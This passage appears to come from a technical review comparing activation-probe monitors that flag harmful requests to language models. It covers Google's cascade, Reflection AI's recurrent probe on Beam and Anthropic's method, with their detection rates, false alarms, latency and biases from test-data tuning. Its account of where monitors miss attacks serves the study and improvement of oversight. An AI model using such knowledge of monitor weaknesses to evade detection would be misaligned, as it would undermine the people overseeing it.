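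The differences among the better designs are also uncertain. The researchers removed long attacks whose underlying request had appeared in training, and the published percentages are consistent with about 231 attacks remaining. Miss rates of 3.0% and 4.8% would then mean 7 and 11 missed attacks, a difference well within sampling error.

Each probe was trained from 100 random seeds, and the seed with the lowest validation error was kept. Compared with the median seed, this lowered test error by a mean of 0.8 percentage points and a median of 0.3. Switching from the averaged linear probe to the best design lowered test error by 3.9 points. The choice of seed made almost no difference for the averaged linear probe, as expected for a nearly convex fit. The validation data contained no long prompts, so they could not be used to identify which seeds would handle long prompts well.

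Google's cascade uses the probe's classification when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of the test prompts to Gemini gave a lower error than using the probe or Gemini alone. That share would differ on live traffic, where attacks are far rarer than in the test data.

Kramár and colleagues say their findings guided the probes now running in Gemini, but they report no alarm rates from that deployment. Other researchers can repeat the public-task experiments, which used the open model Gemma-2-9B, but not the cyberattack experiments.

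### Reflection AI's recurrent probe

Alfano and colleagues monitor Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, during long sessions in which it uses tools. Their probe reads the input to one layer, compresses each token's 5,120 activations to 64 features with a small neural network, and feeds these to a recurrent unit, which carries a memory from token to token. In simplified form, the memory h changes as follows:

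hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ cₜ

Both the new content cₜ and the gate gₜ, a number between 0 and 1, depend on the current token. With a fixed gate, the update would be an exponential moving average. A learned gate lets the probe retain information about a suspicious request through pages of routine tool output. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with 5,121 for a linear probe on the same layer.

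The labels are finer-grained than in the other two systems. A language model divides each conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labels each chunk by answering a fixed set of policy questions. If the answers don't settle the label, the chunk stays unlabelled and serves only as context. Training uses softmax weights within each chunk, as in Anthropic's method, but with a temperature of 0.1. A token that scores half a point above another then gets about 150 times its weight, so the highest score in the chunk dominates the loss.

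The conversations came from deployment data, an automated attack campaign and two outside suppliers. Alfano and colleagues used 52,387 for training, 6,390 for validation and 6,282 for testing, and kept related conversations in the same split. They chose the settings on the validation data and set the thresholds there too, at the 5% limit on benign conversations. These are the results on the test data:

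| Monitor | Harmful chunks flagged | Benign chunks flagged | Harmful conversations flagged | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Neural network on single tokens | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K3 as a text monitor | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

In the headline comparison, the probe scored 93.1% and Kimi K3 scored 72.7%, but the 5% target applies to conversations rather than chunks, and the probe also flagged more benign chunks than Kimi K3. The two monitors are almost equal at the conversation level, but the probe is better at locating the harmful part. It keeps this advantage when both monitors flag the same share of benign chunks. Over chunk false positive rates up to 10%, the standardised partial AUROC was 0.884 for the probe and 0.781 for Kimi K3.

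Most of the false alarms occurred in conversations that also contained something harmful. The probe flagged 21% of the benign chunks there but only 0.8% of those in wholly benign conversations. Many of the flagged chunks that the researchers read appeared to be harmful after all, so the judge's labels probably make the probe's false positive rate look too high.

The labels also favour the probe because it was trained on about a million chunks labelled by the same procedure as the test set, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per chunk. The result therefore measures agreement with that labelling procedure. On isolated requests from CyberSecEval, a public cybersecurity benchmark, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and Kimi K3 caught 75.5%, but the probe flagged about twice as many benign requests as Kimi K3 did.

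Alfano and colleagues did not test a plain linear probe. The closest model they tested was the neural network that scores each token separately, without a memory. Adding the memory raised detection by 9.8 points for chunks but by only 1.4 points for conversations, so it would help an operator who wants to block a particular action much more than one who reviews whole conversations.

The choice of labels also matters. In matched experiments with the recurrent probe, training on one label per conversation detected harmful conversations slightly better than training on chunks (a partial AUROC of 0.960 against 0.943 at one learning rate), but it was much worse at locating harmful requests (0.654 against 0.896).

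Results also depended heavily on the source of the conversations. The probe flagged 2.5% of benign conversations from the synthetic campaign and 6.9% of those from deployment data. It caught 97.8% of the harmful conversations from the campaign and 92.5% of those from deployment data. A version trained only on the campaign had a partial AUROC of 0.937 on new campaign conversations and 0.698 on the other sources. Training on a mixture of similar size raised the partial AUROC on the other sources to 0.836 and lowered it on campaign conversations only to 0.930. This is the clearest evidence in the three reports that synthetic data alone would have given a misleading estimate of a probe's performance.

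The paper also measures how much a probe slows a deployed system. Beam ran on four graphics processors, served 64 users at once and held back each token until the probe had scored it. The probe added negligible arithmetic, but waiting for its scores caused a noticeable delay. When the probe shared one of the four processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Reserving a fifth processor for the probe reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but required 25% more hardware.

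Alfano and colleagues report these benchmark results rather than alarm rates from live use. Outsiders cannot check the labels on the deployment conversations, and the published prompt for the text monitors leaves out the 42 detailed policy questions.

### How much the use of test data matters

Anthropic and Google both used test data to make choices, and both disclose this in their papers. Cunningham and colleagues combined the probe with a classifier, using the weight that minimised the success rate of attacks on the test exchanges. This probably biased the result only slightly. With 7,000 independent exchanges and a success rate of 1.4%, the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points. If the researchers tried 20 weights and the errors in the results had a correlation of 0.95, the lowest measured success rate would be too low by about 0.06 percentage points. Exchanges by the same attacker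 are not independent, so the bias may be somewhat larger. But equal weighting, which needs no tuning, did almost as well, so the benefit of combining the two detectors doesn't depend on the tuned weight.

Cunningham and colleagues also used these exchanges to compare loss functions, window lengths and numbers of layers, a less visible use of the data that may matter more. The reported 1.4% is the result for the best combination, so it is probably slightly too low. The later attacks on the finished system were new and therefore provide a cleaner test, but they test the whole cascade rather than the probe alone.

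Kramár and colleagues varied the cascade's deferral thresholds and plotted the results on the test data. They argue that this is harmless because they varied only one parameter. Each cascade has two thresholds, though the best pairs form a single curve ordered by running cost. The published error rates and apparent sample sizes imply that the test error has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, mostly because there were only 812 long benign prompts. Under the same assumptions as for Anthropic's weight, picking the lowest point on the curve would understate the error by just under 0.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the chosen probe by 0.6 points, so this bias cannot explain why adding Flash improved on the probe alone. It could explain part of the cascade's lead over Flash alone, where the confidence intervals overlap.

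AlphaEvolve's search is a more serious case because the score that guided it included some long prompts, which the main comparison treats as unseen. Kramár and colleagues retrained the resulting designs on the final training data, but the designs had already been selected using that score, so the 4.8% miss rate on long attacks is not a fully held-out result. The design also did well on the public tasks with Gemma, which suggests that it was not merely fitted to the long prompts.

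The effect can be much larger when the candidates really differ, as the seeds do. For the moving-average linear probe, the seed chosen on validation data had a test error of 8.6%, while the best of the 100 seeds on the test data had 4.7%. Part of that gap reflects real differences between seeds, but a builder who reported 4.7% could only have found that seed by using the test set.
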